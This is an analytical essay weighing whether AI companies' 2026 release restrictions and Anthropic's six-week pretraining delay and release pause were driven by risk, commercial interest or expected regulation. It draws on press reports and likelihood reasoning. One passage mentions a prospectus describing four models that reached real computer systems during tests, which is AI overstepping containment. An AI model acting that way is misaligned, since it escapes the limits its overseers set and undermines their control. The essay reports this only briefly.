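Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October, after 13 days. This weighs slightly against the view that Google restricted it because of an expected reaction, since the political pressure had not gone away. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the November midterm election as defined partly by a voter backlash against AI. A company that mainly feared the public would have had reason to wait until after the vote. Instead, according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four of its most advanced Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

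But a short restriction also requires little sacrifice. Two weeks of limited access would have been enough to get a headline about Google's caution, and may also have helped the company manage demand for computing capacity.

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, which the White House had requested, also lasted 13 days. The match may well be a coincidence, but because the government's testing process is secret, the right entry under Step 1 is only "no known government involvement".

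With so little evidence, the analyst should stay close to the prior. The best-supported reading is that this was an ordinary staged release, which Google would have carried out in about the same form anyway to see how selected users fared before admitting everyone. The strongest alternative, which is nearly as likely, is that it was a brief gesture in response to the scrutiny in September.

A dated safety report covering both 30 September and 13 October would be the most useful evidence. If Google finished a safeguard or an important test between those dates, concern about risk probably drove the restriction. If nothing about the model or its safeguards changed, an expected regulatory reaction or commercial interest becomes the better explanation.

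### Anthropic's training delay and release pause

Anthropic's case is easy to misreport because Amodei described several limits in the same essay on 30 November.

| Measure | What Anthropic limited | Reason Amodei gave | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | The start of pretraining for its next model, moved from November to January | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | In January, or later if progress is unsatisfactory |
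| Release pause | The general release of new frontier models | Classifiers not yet good enough at detecting misuse | When the classifiers improve |
| Internal limit | Employees' use of a frontier model | Further testing, monitoring and controls | No date given |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. The pretraining delay is not strictly a deployment restriction, because the model does not exist yet, but an analyst can examine it in the same way as OpenAI's training pauses in the summer.

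Press reports don't always distinguish between these measures. Johnson writes that Anthropic is delaying the public release of its latest model and that this gives researchers six more weeks. A reader could conclude that a finished model will come out in January. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also leads with the postponed launches, but mentions the training delay separately. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) refers to a training delay, and a CNN report carried by Scripps News clearly distinguishes that delay from the release pause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the training delay leaves Anthropic's current models available.

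#### When Anthropic decided on the delay

Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus it published on 26 October, more than three weeks before its shares began trading on 19 November. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company said in the filing that it had put off pretraining a new base model to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Some readers were suspicious because the announcement came 11 days after trading began, but investors could read about the delay before they could buy the shares on the market.

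Anthropic also made the decision before the midterm election, so the result cannot have caused it. The company could still have expected stricter regulation, since the Democratic leader in the House had said in September that AI regulation would be a priority for a new majority. One commenter on LessWrong was uneasy that the six weeks would end around the time the new Congress is seated.

Amodei wrote that the delay was not prompted by any safety or security incident, or by a credible concern that one had occurred. The prospectus did describe four models that had reached real computer systems during tests, but Anthropic responded to those incidents with the separate halts described under Step 3. If Amodei's statement is accurate, the delay was a precaution, and there is no particular finding that outsiders could check.

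#### Whether the delay is real

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the strongest sceptical case. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. The article still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Others suspect that Anthropic would have waited anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the later stages. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker claimed that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented this as moral restraint.

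A missed deadline does not easily explain some of Anthropic's other actions. The company moved dozens of technical employees from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computers. Hundreds of employees would notice if these claims were false. However, the company could have done all this during a gap already in its schedule.

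How much the delay hurt Anthropic is uncertain too. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued and made up for part of the lost time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, but Tech Trenches warns against inferring more from the rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

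Commercial interest may explain much of the delay. Stolen weights could give criminals or hostile governments a powerful model without safeguards, but they would also give competitors Anthropic's most valuable property. The prospectus mentioned only theft in the passage that NDTV summarises. Amodei added alignment as a reason in his essay. The evidence is therefore better for the security motive than for the alignment motive.

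Anthropic's position on slowing down makes the decision a little more informative. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that the company would not slow its development alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. A company that had just told its investors to expect this had less need to announce a delay that no competitor had matched.

The evidence best supports the reading that Anthropic did postpone the training run, mainly to secure the weights, and would have done so even if it had expected no regulatory reaction. By the definitions used here, that makes the delay risk-driven, though the firm was probably protecting its property as well as the public. The strongest alternative explanation is that the run would have started in January anyway and Anthropic described a convenient gap as restraint.

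The training schedule from before the decision would do the most to change this judgement, if it showed the planned start date and the computers reserved for training. The evaluation group METR might have been able to see it, because its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. But METR's published findings are about the speed of AI progress, and thezvi writes that developers have not given embedded evaluators full employee access.

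#### The release pause

The evidence is different for the release pause, which is a deployment restriction. Amodei said that Anthropic's misuse classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models require. His explanation connects a danger with a safeguard, as the reason for a risk-driven restriction should. In June, Anthropic had delayed the launch of a precise biology classifier to release Fable 5 sooner, so holding back a model to get better classifiers is a change in its priorities.

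The pause did not stop Anthropic's business. It had released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations on 9 November, so the pause must apply to later or more capable models. Amodei did not publish a score that the classifiers must reach before the pause ends. Anthropic could therefore lift it when the classifiers are ready, or when a competitor's launch makes waiting too expensive, and give the same explanation in either case.

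Anthropic was about to ask Congress for strict rules, so it also had a reason to look consistent. On balance, it probably paused because of the risk, but an expected reaction may have affected the pause's timing or length. The rival explanation is that Anthropic would have released the models with imperfect classifiers if the summer's incidents had not made another failure so damaging. The best evidence would be the classifiers' test results, the standard they had to meet, and the date Anthropic set that standard.

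### What employees believed

On 27 November, three days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported on employees' doubts about releasing internal models. According to Freedom Bunker's account of that week's reporting, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies had models that were far more capable than their public ones and too dangerous to release.

This evidence is about what people inside the firms believed, which public statements cannot establish. If staff argued privately that a model was too dangerous, the company did not invent the danger for an announcement. The report therefore supports the view that Anthropic paused its release because of risk. It is less relevant to OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, because that decision came two months earlier and the sources may have meant other models. It has almost no bearing on Google or on the training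 delay, which concerns a model that does not exist.

The report is weaker evidence because its sources are anonymous. Readers cannot tell how many people spoke, whether they took part in the decisions, or how much of the test results they had seen. Worried employees are more likely to call a reporter than satisfied ones. A company may also like people, especially investors, to hear that it has a model too powerful to sell. And "too dangerous to release" might mean dangerous to the public or to the company's reputation.

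Any large AI developer probably has some employees who think its models are dangerous, whatever its managers' motives. If a reporter could find such sources in 80% of risk-driven cases and 60% of reaction-driven ones, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3. The report and Amodei's essay may also have come from the same internal debate, so they shouldn't be counted as two fully separate signs. A source who named the model, dated the argument and described what the managers decided would provide much stronger evidence.
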